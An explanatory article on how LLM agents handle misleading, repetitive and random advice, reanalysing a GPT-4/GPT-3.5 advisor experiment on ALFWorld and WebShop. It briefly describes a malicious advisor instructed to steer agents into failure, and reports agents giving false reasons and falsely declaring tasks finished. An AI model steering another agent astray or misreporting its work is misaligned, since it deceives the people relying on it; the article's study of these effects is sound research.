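# How language-model agents handle misleading, repetitive and random advice, and why weaker models get confused

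## What does it mean for an agent to take advice from another model?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by choosing one action at a time and reading the result. The task may be shopping on a website, repairing code or playing a text game. Some designs add an advisor, a second model that puts suggestions in the agent's prompt but cannot act. At each step, the agent either follows the suggestion or does something else. The advisor may be better or worse at the task than the agent, and the agent has no sure way to tell which.

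Pairing a large general model with a small network trained for one task is appealing mostly because it saves money. The small network costs little to run, and the large model doesn't have to be retrained. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tried this with two OpenAI models on household tasks. GPT-4 gained a little from suggestions that were often poor, while GPT-3.5 got stuck in loops and failed tasks it could do without advice. The results are dated, since GPT-3.5 is from 2022 and GPT-4 from 2023, and newer models have long surpassed both. But the set-up is simple enough to be a good place to learn the terms.

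### The agent loop

The program that runs an agent first sends the model a prompt containing the goal and the available actions. The model replies with an action. The environment (a website, a game, a computer) executes it and returns a piece of text, the observation. The program appends the action and the observation to the prompt and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, describes this cycle as the core of every AI agent. In OpenAI's version, the cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting a tool. Research set-ups usually add a step limit. Yang and colleagues allowed their language models 20 steps in the shopping task and 35 in the household task, so even a harmless wasted move left fewer steps to finish the task.

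Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give the loop a compact notation. At step $t$ the agent has a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

made up of all observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far, and it draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. The agent's own mistakes stay in that record along with everything else.

An agent receives advice as additional text in its input. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), the advisor reads the same record as the agent and writes a message $m_t$. The program appends the message, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(a_t \mid c_t, m_t)$. The agent's weights do not change, so the advisor can influence the agent only by changing the probabilities of its next action, which in turn affects what follows.

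Studies differ in when and how the agent receives advice. Yang and colleagues put the advice after the observation and the list of permitted actions, just before the request for the next command. It named one action, or up to five, with the instruction to "use this suggestion as a reference and make your own judgement". Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also send advice with every move, and tell the agent that it is a suggestion from an external advisor. Polezhaev and colleagues mostly leave the timing to the agent, which can call the advisor as a tool up to three times per task. The timing matters for repetition because an advisor that sends advice at every step of a 35-step game can give the same bad suggestion 35 times.

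### Two test environments

Much of the evidence on advice comes from two simulated worlds, one a shop and the other a house.

For the shop, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, loaded 1,181,436 real Amazon products into a simulated store and collected 12,087 written shopping instructions. A typical one asks for a folding storage box in faux leather, easy to install, 60x40x40 cm, for under 160 dollars. The agent moves between a search page, a results page, product pages and pages with further product details. It can type a query only on the search page; everywhere else it clicks buttons. Clicking "Buy" ends the task and fixes the reward:

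$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price condition met (0 or 1)}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ is low when the agent buys the wrong kind of product, such as plant-based meat instead of butter. Suppose an instruction has two attributes, one option (the size) and a price ceiling. An agent that buys the right product in the wrong size earns 0.75, which counts as a failure because only $r = 1$ is a success.

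*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores from a robot simulator into text games of six types: put an object somewhere, examine it under a lamp, clean it and put it away, heat it and put it away, cool it and put it away, or put away two objects. The usual test set has 134 games, all in rooms that do not appear in training. The agent issues commands such as "open drawer 2", and a command that fails returns "Nothing happens", without a reason.

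In one of these games, used as an example below, the agent stands in a bathroom with four cabinets, a countertop, two sink basins, a toilet and a few other fixtures. Its task is to clean a bar of soap and put it on the countertop. It does not know where the soap is, so it may waste steps searching the cabinets first. If it walks to the countertop, it reads that a soap bar and a spray bottle are there, and it can finish the job in five more actions: take the soap, go to a sink basin, clean the soap, go back to the countertop and put the soap down.

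Both environments are now dated. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an open 7-billion-parameter model that solved 96.1% of ALFWorld games and 82.6% of WebShop tasks. They list 48.0% and 23.7% for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on the tasks. Older models are also becoming unavailable. Two preview versions of GPT-4 went offline in March 2026, according to a post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

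High ALFWorld scores also prove less than they seem to. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a fixed search order, plus one observed fact per container or surface, is enough to solve the games. Agents trained on them mostly ignore reports that an action failed and follow what the input says, which is a problem if they are going to receive advice. This habit may come from training in which such failures never occur, but the experiments do not isolate that cause. ALFWorld is still useful for studying advice because its goals are explicit and its rooms are small, so an outsider can often see whether a suggestion led toward the goal.

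### Specialists that learn by imitation

The advisors in the 2023 experiment were specialist models, each trained for one task by imitation learning. In imitation learning, the trainer records situations and what an expert did in each, then trains a model to predict the expert's action from the situation.

For WebShop, Yao and colleagues collected training data from 1,012 human shopping sessions. They trained BART, a network that generates text, on 1,421 pairs of instructions and search queries, and BERT, a network that here scores the buttons on a page, on 9,558 individual button choices. The resulting agent is fast, needing under 8 seconds per task on the real Amazon site, where people took 815 seconds on average. It is also fairly good for its size. It solved 29.1% of the 500 test tasks, compared with 9.6% for a rule that buys the first search result and 59.6% for the best human shoppers.

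The ALFWorld specialist, BUTLER, was trained to imitate a hand-written program that breaks each chore into subgoals, and its success varies much more between chores. Versions trained on a single type of chore solved every unseen game of cooling an object and putting it away, but only 24% of those with two objects. One version trained on all six types solved 37%. An agent that receives such a model's suggestions sees the same command format for the chores the specialist handles best and worst.

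Imitators also get stuck, because their training covers the situations an expert gets into, and their own first mistake may lead somewhere an expert never goes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that an imitator that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's situations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in expectation when it acts for $T$ steps itself. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is 25 expected mistakes in the worst case, compared with 0.5 if errors were independent. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the imitator act, asks the expert what it would have done in the situations that come up, adds the answers to the training data and trains the imitator again.

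Even with DAgger training, BUTLER got stuck because ALFWorld responds to a failed action with "Nothing happens," which gives no hint of what to try instead. A model that always outputs its most probable action then tends to repeat the one that failed. BUTLER's short-term memory probably makes this worse, because it stores only distinct recent observations, so a second "Nothing happens" adds nothing to it. Shridhar and colleagues addressed this with beam search, which lists several likely outputs. After a failure, the program tries up to five alternatives until one works. Without beam search, success fell from 37% to 22%. The WebShop specialist has the same weakness and can end up going back and forth between two pages if it always clicks its top-scoring button, so its builders have it pick a button at random, weighted by score.

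### Four kinds of bad advice

A model that gets stuck when it plays can suggest the same useless move over and over when it advises. Advice can also be bad in other ways, and what an agent would have to notice to resist it depends on how it is bad.

Misleading advice leads the agent away from its goal, whether by mistake or by design. In the soap game, when the agent was at the countertop with the soap in view, BUTLER suggested "put handtowel 1 in/on countertop 1", although the task had nothing to do with a hand towel. At another point in the same task, BUTLER correctly suggested going to the countertop, so a single bad suggestion doesn't prove that an advisor is worthless.

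Repetitive advice is the same suggestion given step after step, although it no longer helps. In a game about examining a mug under a desk lamp, BUTLER suggested "go to shelf 2" to an agent that had just tried that command and received the reply "Nothing happens". The suggestion had been sensible earlier, since a mug could well be on a shelf, and its wording doesn't show that it is no longer useful.

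Random advice is drawn without regard to the task. Yang and colleagues tried it only in WebShop, but we can construct an example in ALFWorld. At the countertop in the soap game, the agent has 17 permitted actions. A uniform draw might produce "go to toilet 1", and it has a one in seventeen chance of producing the correct move, "take soapbar 1 from countertop 1".

Malicious advice is misleading advice from an advisor instructed to make the agent fail. Robinson and colleagues give their malicious advisor the correct solution and tell it to steer the agent away from the best choice or toward the worst one. A benevolent advisor gets the same information but is told to help. Their tasks involve websites, online listings and code, but the same thing could happen in the soap game. An advisor told that the soap is on the countertop could recommend one cabinet after another, with a good reason each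 time, until the agent runs out of steps. An honest but mistaken specialist might recommend the same cabinets; the two advisors differ in their instructions, which the agent never sees.

### Measuring what advice does

Three numbers describe how an agent fares. The success rate is the share of all attempted tasks that it solves. The completion rate is the share that it brings to an end, rightly or wrongly, before its steps run out; in WebShop this is the purchase rate. Precision is the share of completed tasks that it solved correctly. For $N$ attempted tasks, $C$ completed and $S$ solved,

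$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{C}{N} \times \frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{or success} = \text{completion} \times \text{precision}.$$

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 without an advisor on 50 WebShop tasks. It bought something in 34 of them, a completion rate of 0.68, and 12 of those 34 purchases were right, a precision of 0.353. Its success rate was therefore 0.68 × 0.353 = 0.24. The rule that buys the first search result completed all 50 tasks and got 3 right, for a success rate of 1.00 × 0.06 = 0.06. Getting caught in a loop lowers an agent's completion rate, and settling for the wrong product lowers its precision. Advice can raise one and lower the other, which the success rate alone would not show.

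None of the three shows how the agent treated the advice. The obvious statistic for that is the follow rate, the share of suggestions that the agent carries out, and it is a poor guide to judgement. What matters is discernment, which means following useful suggestions more often than harmful ones. It takes two rates to see it: $f_u$, how often the agent follows useful advice, and $f_h$, how often it follows harmful advice. Take an advisor that makes 100 suggestions, 20 useful and 80 harmful, to each of two invented agents:

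| | Useful advice followed | Harmful advice followed | All advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 80% |
| Agent B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 80% |

An agent that rejects most of a bad advisor's suggestions can have excellent judgement or none. Suppose two agents each reject 80 of 100 suggestions, and 20 of the 100 are useful. Agent A chooses well which suggestions to follow, while agent B chooses at random. Their rejection rates can still match because the overall follow rate is a weighted average, $q f_u + (1-q) f_h$, where $q$ is the useful share of the advice (here 0.2), and $f_u$ and $f_h$ are the rates at which the agent follows useful and harmful advice.

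Counting rejections is not enough to measure the two rates, because someone also has to label each suggestion as useful or harmful. Some suggestions are neither, such as looking around the room when this uses a step and reveals nothing. Yang and colleagues counted agreement whenever the agent's action matched a suggestion, but an agent that was already going to take the soap would also match advice to take it. To tell whether a suggestion changed the agent's action, researchers have to run the agent from the same point without the suggestion.

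## What did the experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 find, and how much does it prove?

With suggestions from a specialist model, GPT-4 went from 65 wins to 69 in 134 ALFWorld games, while GPT-3.5 went from 10 wins to 4. Yang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 can tell useful advice from useless advice and that GPT-3.5 is easily confused. Changes this small often arise by chance, so the win counts don't establish either claim. The evidence is much better for the narrower claim that bad advice stopped GPT-3.5 from ending its tasks. This happened in both test environments, and the effect is far too large to be luck.

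### How the advice reached the agent

The experiment used Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gives a language model a goal in plain words and runs it in a loop without step-by-step guidance. At each step, the model writes its thoughts, reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan, then issues a command. Yang and colleagues presented every possible action to the model as a tool with one to three worked examples, because instructions without examples gave poor results. They set the sampling temperature to 0.01, so the models nearly always produced their most probable reply.

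Their own contribution is the Additional Opinions algorithm, which changes how the program builds the prompt at each step:

1. The program puts the goal and the general instructions into the prompt.
2. The specialist model proposes its best action for the current situation, or its best five.
3. If there is a proposal, the program wraps it in a template and adds it to the prompt. Otherwise it adds only the usual request for a command.

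The template introduced the action with "Here's one suggestion for the command" but left out where the suggestion came from, how often that source was right, and whether the same suggestion had already failed. An agent could check its record for earlier failures, but it had no direct information about the source or how often it was right.

In WebShop, the advisor was a shopping specialist trained on human sessions. It could see product images, which the language models could not. In ALFWorld, the advisor was the text-reading part of BUTLER, and it gave only one suggestion per step because a trial with five would have cost too much. Both specialists also played alone for comparison, with a limit of 100 steps in WebShop and 50 in ALFWorld, while the language models had 20 and 35.

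The agents were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and Vicuna, an open model that could not produce replies in the required format and scored zero everywhere. The shopping test used only the first 50 instructions in a fixed order, mainly because GPT-4 was expensive to run. These 50 may have been slightly harder than usual, since the specialist solved 22.7% of them, compared with the 29.1% that Yao and colleagues measured on their 500 test instructions. A gap of that size could also be due to chance.

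### The results

The WebShop results are below. The last column is the average reward (out of 100) divided by the purchase rate. A task without a purchase earns nothing, so this gives the average quality of the agent's purchases.

| WebShop, 50 tasks | Success rate | Purchase rate | Precision | Reward per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.120 | 0.860 | 0.140 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5, one suggestion | 0.200 | 0.830 | 0.241 | 57.5 |
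| GPT-3.5, five suggestions | 0.230 | 0.820 | 0.279 | 64.4 |
| GPT-3.5, one random suggestion | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.136 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.240 | 0.680 | 0.353 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4, one suggestion | 0.300 | 0.830 | 0.361 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4, five suggestions | 0.320 | 0.860 | 0.372 | 71.6 |
| Claude alone | 0.140 | 0.960 | 0.146 | 49.6 |
| Claude, one suggestion | 0.240 | 0.890 | 0.270 | 54.6 |
| Claude, five suggestions | 0.220 | 0.960 | 0.229 | 54.2 |
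| Specialist alone | 0.227 | 1.000 | 0.227 | 57.7 |
| Buying the first search result | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.060 | 44.6 |

In the ALFWorld table, the last column multiplies completion by precision. It should equal the success rate, and in several rows it does not.

| ALFWorld, 134 games | Wins | Success rate | Completion rate | Precision | Completion × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 10 | 0.075 | 0.866 | 0.078 | 0.068 |
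| GPT-3.5, one suggestion | 4 | 0.030 | 0.470 | 0.048 | 0.023 |
| GPT-4 alone | 65 | 0.485 | 0.582 | 0.628 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4, one suggestion | 69 | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.789 | 0.418 |
| Claude alone | 11 | 0.082 | 0.791 | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| Claude, one suggestion | 12 | 0.090 | 0.687 | 0.130 | 0.089 |
| Specialist alone | 41 | 0.306 | 0.441 | 1.000 | 0.441 |
| Specialist without beam search | 24 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 1.000 | 0.179 |

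In WebShop, the specialist's suggestions nearly doubled GPT-3.5's success rate, a larger gain than GPT-4's. Only random suggestions in WebShop and BUTLER's suggestions in the household tasks hurt GPT-3.5.

With BUTLER's advice, GPT-3.5 won 4 ALFWorld games, fewer than either model won alone. This is odd because BUTLER was a much better player than GPT-3.5. BUTLER won 41 games alone, or 24 without beam search, which tries alternatives after a failed command. If GPT-3.5 had carried out every suggestion, it would have played roughly as well as BUTLER, allowing for the shorter step limit. So a better advisor can still make an agent perform worse if the agent follows the advice at the wrong moments.

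### Did advice change what the agents chose, or whether they finished?

Random advice halved GPT-3.5's success rate in WebShop, from 0.12 to 0.06. One might expect that the random suggestions led it to buy the wrong things, but its purchases were as good as before. Precision barely moved, from 0.140 to 0.136. Those two figures rest on only 6 correct purchases out of 43 and 3 out of 22, so reward per purchase is the better measure, as it also gives credit for partly correct purchases. It was 51.0 without advice and 50.8 with random advice. The purchase rate fell from 0.86 to 0.44. In other words, GPT-3.5 bought products of the same quality and bought them half as often, because in 28 of the 50 tasks it never got as far as buying anything. (The tasks that it did finish may have been the easier ones, which would hide some loss of quality.)

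The bad suggestions probably hurt performance mainly by causing detours, such as going back to the search page or opening irrelevant products, which used up the 20 steps. If they had mainly led the agent to press "Buy" on the wrong product, tasks would have ended early and the purchase rate would have risen, but it fell.

Good advice helped the two OpenAI models in different ways. With five suggestions from the specialist, GPT-3.5 bought slightly less often, but the quality of its purchases rose from 51.0 to 64.4. GPT-4 already chose well when it bought something, but it bought nothing in 16 of 50 tasks. Advice reduced that to 7. Its success rate rose by a third, from 0.24 to 0.32, mostly because its purchase rate rose by 26%, while its precision rose by 5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a second opinion may help GPT-4 overcome its own biases. The figures fit another explanation at least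 as well, which is that the suggestions helped GPT-4 reach a purchase before it ran out of steps.

In ALFWorld, the language models completed many games without winning them, presumably by declaring the task done when it was not. Every game that BUTLER completes is a win, because the simulator stops its games when it reaches the goal. GPT-3.5 without advice completed 116 games and won 10 of them. With BUTLER's suggestions, it completed 63 and won 4, and the number it left unfinished rose from 18 to 71.

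Of the 53 completions that GPT-3.5 lost, about 47 were false finishes and 6 were wins. A user might prefer an agent that is still searching to one that wrongly reports success. The drop in completions is good evidence that advice changed what GPT-3.5 did, but by itself it is weak evidence of how many wins the advice prevented.

GPT-4 completed slightly fewer games with advice than without it (71 versus 78), but won a larger share of them. The advice seems to have reduced false finishes, though the size of the reduction is uncertain because GPT-4's rows in the table do not add up.

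### Figures that do not add up

If every win is a completed game, success rate must equal completion rate times precision. All the WebShop rows pass this check within rounding, but five of the eight ALFWorld rows fail it. In the row for GPT-4 alone, 65 wins out of 78 completed games would give a precision of 0.833, but the published figure is 0.628.

GPT-4's completion and precision figures fit each other, but its win counts seem to come from a separate count. Winning 49 of 78 completed games would give the published precision of 0.628, and winning 56 of 71 would give 0.789. With the reported 65 and 69 wins, no whole number of completed games gives those precisions. The simulator may have registered wins in games that the agent never declared finished. That would reconcile the language models' rows but not BUTLER's, which has fewer wins than completed games despite a precision of 1.000.

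Depending on which columns are right, GPT-4's wins rose from 65 to 69 or from 49 to 56, and its false finishes fell from 13 to 2 or from 29 to 15. For GPT-3.5, the columns differ by only one win in each row, so its wins fell from 10 to 4 or from 9 to 3. The mismatch doesn't change the direction of any of these results.

### How much of this could be chance?

Yang and colleagues write that their method "significantly enhances performance", but they report no significance tests. Fisher's exact test can be applied to the published counts to find the probability $p$ of a difference at least as large as the observed one if advice had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when $p$ is below 0.05.

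| Comparison, without and with advice | Tasks solved | $p$ | Tasks brought to an end | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, WebShop, random advice | 6 → 3 of 50 | 0.49 | 43 → 22 | 0.00002 |
| GPT-3.5, ALFWorld, BUTLER's advice | 10 → 4 of 134 | 0.17 | 116 → 63 | below 0.000000001 |
| GPT-4, WebShop, five suggestions | 12 → 16 of 50 | 0.50 | 34 → 43 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, ALFWorld, BUTLER's advice | 65 → 69 of 134 | 0.71 | 78 → 71 | 0.46 |

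None of the changes in tasks solved is close to statistically significant, even with the alternative ALFWorld win counts ($p$ = 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and 0.45 for GPT-4). But both of GPT-3.5's drops in completion are highly significant.

This difference between the two kinds of count arises because GPT-3.5 solved so few tasks on its own that the number solved had little room to fall, while completion rates of 86% had much more. In WebShop it made 6 correct purchases, and only a fall to zero would have been significant. A fall to one would have given a $p$ of 0.11. In ALFWorld, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 7.5% to 3% would need about 385 games in each condition, almost three times as many as the test set contains.

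The tests above treat the two conditions as separate samples, although the agents faced the same tasks in both. A paired test, which looks only at the tasks whose outcome changed, would be more sensitive. It needs individual results, and the paper gives only totals, but these are enough to calculate the range of possible $p$ values. For GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld, the paired $p$ would be 0.03 if all 4 games won with advice were among the 10 won without it, and 0.18 if none were. The fall in wins might therefore be significant in a paired test. GPT-4's rise from 65 to 69 could not be, because its lowest possible $p$ is 0.125.

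The study is interesting because of the contrast between the two models. An approximate test of whether advice changed the odds of success by a different factor for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4 gives a $p$ of about 0.10 for wins in ALFWorld and below 0.0001 for completed games. So BUTLER's advice almost certainly had a different effect on how often the two models finished, but it is less clear that it had a different effect on how often they won.

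GPT-4's results alone do not show that it benefited from advice. Its 12 correct purchases in 50 tasks are compatible with a true success rate from 14% to 37%, and both of its results with advice fall within that range. GPT-4 improved under all three kinds of advice, which is perhaps encouraging, but two of the three used the same 50 instructions and the same advisor.

### What the transcripts show

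Yang and colleagues print several steps from the experiment. In one, from the soap game, GPT-4 wrote that BUTLER's hand-towel suggestion was "not relevant to the task" and took the soap.

GPT-3.5's example comes from the game with the mug and the desk lamp. Without advice, it went to shelf 2, saw a credit card and a pen, reasoned that a mug might be on one of the other shelves, desks or drawers, and chose shelf 3. With advice, it followed BUTLER's suggestion to go to shelf 2, although it was already there and its latest command had just failed. It wrote that it had not found the desk lamp there and had to look again in case it had missed something, and it criticised itself for not being thorough enough the first time.

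GPT-3.5's reason sounds sensible but doesn't match its command. It wrote that it would examine the shelf, and "examine shelf 2" was a permitted action, but it sent "go to shelf 2", which could achieve nothing because it was already there. Examining the shelf would not have helped much either, since the shelf had held only a credit card and a pen.

The comparison between these two transcripts is weaker than it looks, because they differ in more than the suggestion. In the unadvised case, GPT-3.5 had just read what was on the shelf, while in the advised case it had just read "Nothing happens" and had already repeated itself at least once. Earlier suggestions may have brought it to that point, but we can't tell from the transcript whether GPT-3.5 would have left the shelf if the program had withheld this suggestion. The explanation is also limited evidence, because a model can write one to fit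 a command it would have given anyway.

GPT-4 also gave doubtful reasons when it followed advice. In the soap game, it accepted BUTLER's suggestion to go to the countertop, saying it had checked all the cabinets. The permitted actions show that it was at cabinet 3, and its attempt to open cabinet 4 had just failed. Its reason was false unless it had searched cabinet 4 earlier. The suggestion was good, so the doubtful reason did no harm.

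Something similar happened in a shopping task that called for a folding storage box of 60x40x40 cm. The specialist suggested a product whose title was cut off at "40x40x". GPT-4 clicked on it and wrote that it matched the size requirement. Two other products on the page had the right size in their titles and cost less, although neither title mentioned folding. The suggested product may have come in other sizes, so the click wasn't necessarily wrong, but nothing on the page supported GPT-4's reason. In another shopping task, GPT-4 declined the specialist's suggestion to go back to the search page because it had already found a suitable hair towel for $4.99.

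The transcripts therefore support a more modest claim than the paper's. GPT-4 gave good reasons for rejecting two useless suggestions, but its record did not support its reasons for accepting two plausible ones. These few steps were selected to illustrate the paper's conclusions, so they cannot show how often either model behaved this way.

### A check against the permitted actions

In both ALFWorld examples of bad suggestions, the prompt containing the suggestion also listed the actions the agent was allowed to take. At the countertop, the list didn't include putting down a hand towel, since the agent wasn't holding one. At shelf 2, the list had 22 entries but not "go to shelf 2", because the agent was already there. The useful suggestion, to go to the countertop, was on the list. A program that checked each suggestion against the list would have correctly separated the useful one from the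 two bad ones.

BUTLER can suggest impossible actions because it writes its commands word by word instead of choosing from a list. Shridhar and colleagues first trained it with lists of candidate commands, but it learned too little about which actions work on which objects and failed completely when they moved it to the visual version of the house. Writing commands freely made sense when BUTLER was the player, but when it is an advisor, its impossible commands go straight into another model's prompt.

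Filtering out impossible suggestions would have been easy. The Additional Opinions algorithm already has a branch for steps without a suggestion from the specialist, so the program could drop an impossible one and continue as usual. It could also use BUTLER's next-best command.

This makes the experiment weaker evidence about the models' judgement. If many of BUTLER's bad suggestions were impossible, GPT-4 could reject them by looking at the list, without weighing whether they served the goal. GPT-3.5's mistake would then be not checking the list. The paper does not report how many suggestions were impossible, so we can't generalise from the three examples.

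A filter would also have missed a good deal of bad advice. In one of the paper's records of BUTLER playing alone, it went to shelf 12 dozens of times in a row when it was supposed to put a watch in a safe. A check against the list of permitted actions would catch such repeats as long as the player stays at the shelf. But when BUTLER advises, another model does the moving. Once that agent walks away, "go to shelf 12" is permitted again, and the same useless suggestion would pass. In another game, BUTLER had to put a pepper shaker in a drawer. It put a salt shaker there instead, then kept going to the same cabinet. The filter would have let it take the wrong shaker, because that is a permitted action.

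In WebShop, a filter would have removed almost nothing, because the specialist chooses among the buttons on the page. The specialist suggested going back to the search page when a suitable hair towel was already in view, which was bad advice that the agent could carry out. GPT-4 had to compare the products with the instruction to reject it, so this is a better example of judgement than the hand towel.

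### Why did rejecting most of the advice not protect GPT-3.5?

GPT-3.5 disagreed with 76.9% of BUTLER's suggestions, Claude with 81.4% and GPT-4 with 85.4%. Yang and colleagues take these high rates as a sign that language models have an inherent ability to filter out misleading advice, but note that rejecting suggestions did not help every model equally. The models differed less in how often they disagreed than in their results. It seems strange that GPT-3.5 could reject three suggestions in four and still finish barely half as many games.

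A high rejection rate is weak evidence that an agent filters advice, because an agent with many possible actions will usually choose something other than the suggestion even without evaluating it. An agent picking at random from the 22 permitted actions at shelf 2 would match a given suggestion at most one time in 22 on average. It would disagree more than 95% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

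The counting method also inflates the disagreement rate. In ALFWorld, a suggestion counted as followed only if the agent's command matched it exactly. If GPT-3.5 had acted on its stated intention in the mug game and sent "examine shelf 2", that would have counted as disagreement with "go to shelf 2", even though the suggestion had probably kept its attention on the shelf.

Even a low follow rate can do harm in a game with 35 steps. GPT-3.5 followed 23.1% of the suggestions, which means about 8 steps in a full-length game, compared with about 5 for GPT-4. The harm depends on which suggestions it followed. Eight sensible moves spread over the game would do none, but eight visits to the same shelf would use up nearly a quarter of the steps. The average also doesn't show how much the games differed. GPT-3.5 could have ignored BUTLER in most of them and copied it for long stretches in others,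 since repeated commands in the record can make another repetition more likely.

But copying can't be the whole explanation. We can estimate a rough upper limit from the totals by assuming that BUTLER made a suggestion at every step and that every unfinished game ran for the full 35 steps. With advice, GPT-3.5 left 71 games unfinished, which makes 2,485 steps. The 63 games it completed add at most 2,205 more, for a maximum of 4,690 suggestions. GPT-3.5 followed 23.1% of the suggestions, or at most about 1,083. Even if all of these were in the unfinished games, they would average about 15 per game, which is fewer than half the steps. So in a typical unfinished game, most of GPT-3.5's commands were not exact copies of what BUTLER had just suggested.

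Something else must have used up the remaining steps. GPT-3.5 may have repeated its own earlier commands after BUTLER had started a loop, or tried small variations on the suggestions, as it did when it examined the shelf. The extra text may also have distracted it from the task even when it rejected the suggestions. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

The follow rates also cannot show whether the models could tell useful suggestions from harmful ones, because the paper does not separate the two. GPT-4's lower follow rate may mean that it avoided more bad suggestions, or just that it had better ideas of its own and needed less help.

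The WebShop figures have the same problem, because it is easier to match one of five suggestions than a single one. GPT-4's choice matched the specialist's single suggestion 54.9% of the time, and with five suggestions it matched at least one of them 60.2% of the time. The paper presents this increase as a partial explanation for GPT-4's better results with five suggestions. But a page of search results typically has 12 buttons, so a random click would match one of five different suggestions 42% of the time. The increase of 5 percentage points is smaller than one might expect just from having more suggestions to match, so it doesn't suggest that GPT-4 made more use of the advice.

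### What the experiment left out

The most important gap is that GPT-4 never received random advice. The paper links GPT-3.5's poor result with random suggestions to its trouble with BUTLER, and takes both as signs that the model is easily confused. Without the same test on GPT-4 or Claude, it is impossible to know whether a stronger model would have resisted random suggestions or also run out of steps. Only the ALFWorld experiment compares strong and weak models under bad advice.

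The test is also hard to interpret, because Yang and colleagues say they tried it "out of curiosity" and do not describe how they drew the suggestions. Different methods would test an agent's judgement in quite different ways. An agent could always click a random button from the current page, but it usually could not select a random product number from elsewhere in the shop, so that suggestion would be easier to recognise as useless. On the search page, where the agent has to type a query, the suggestion might have been another task's query or a string of unrelated words.

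The experiment used few runs. In WebShop, each language model played the 50 tasks once without advice, because its results hardly varied at such a low temperature. Results varied more with the specialist's advice, so the published figures for that condition are averages of two runs. The paper does not report how many runs were used for random advice or for the language models in ALFWorld, and it gives no measure of spread for any condition. Since a single early mistake can send an agent into a loop, the advised agents' results may depend a good deal on chance events that one or two runs would not reveal.

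The experiment also changed several things at once. The specialist's advice in WebShop could be followed and was often useful, while BUTLER's advice in ALFWorld was repetitive and sometimes impossible to follow. But the two environments also differ in length, number of choices and how clearly they report errors. Any of these differences may explain why GPT-3.5 improved in one environment and got worse in the other. A fairer comparison would have given the same agent good and bad suggestions in the same games. It would also have tested the effect of adding a harmless sentence to the prompt, to separate the effect of bad content from that of extra text.

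The paper does not break down the ALFWorld results by type of chore. BUTLER, the advisor, was much better at some chores than at others. If GPT-4's additional wins came from chores that BUTLER did well, and GPT-3.5's losses from chores where BUTLER got stuck, that would support the paper's explanation. If the gains and losses were scattered across all six types, chance would better explain GPT-4's small improvement.

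## Why does random or irrelevant input hurt an agent, and when can it help?

An agent in the soap game that follows the random suggestion "go to toilet 1" loses two steps, one going there and one coming back. If it stays at the countertop, it still has to read the suggestion and disregard it. The program also calls the sentence a suggestion, which implies that it is relevant to the task in a way that a line from a novel in the same place would not.

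Researchers have tested the effect of extra text many times, and a few studies come close to testing implied relevance. The effect of lost steps is harder to isolate, because researchers would have to give the agent back every step it spent on a useless suggestion, and none of the studies below does this. This gap matters because lost steps are the most likely reason random advice halved the number of purchases GPT-3.5 made in WebShop without making those purchases worse.

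### Placebo thoughts

In ReAct prompting, the agent writes down thoughts between its actions. It learns to do this from two solved games in its prompt, which contain thoughts such as "Now I find a spraybottle (2). Next, I need to take it." Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, rewrote these thoughts to test what they contribute. A placebo version encouraged the agent to take a deep breath and work step by step, without mentioning the task. Another version replaced the guidance with impossible actions and the reply "Nothing happens". They also ran the agents on examples without any thoughts.

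| ALFWorld success rate, % | Games | No thoughts | Useful thoughts | Placebo thoughts | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 134 | 34.3 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 134 | 44.0 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 60 | – | 23.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 60 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 36.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus | 60 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 30.0 | 53.3 |

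Both versions of GPT-4 did better with placebo thoughts than with useful ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly changed, and GPT-3.5 Instruct lost about 10 points. All of these differences could be chance, but Claude Opus's fall from 34 wins with useful thoughts to 18 with placebo ones probably isn't (Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.006$). So uninformative text hurt one of the five models, and it wasn't one of the weaker ones. The June version of GPT-4 did best with no thoughts, winning 42 games compared with 16 with useful thoughts, so even useful guidance seems to have hurt it.

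The WebShop results provide little evidence, because no model solved more than 8% of the tasks under any prompt. GPT-4 solved 2 of 50 with useful thoughts, 3 with placebo thoughts and 4 with no thoughts.

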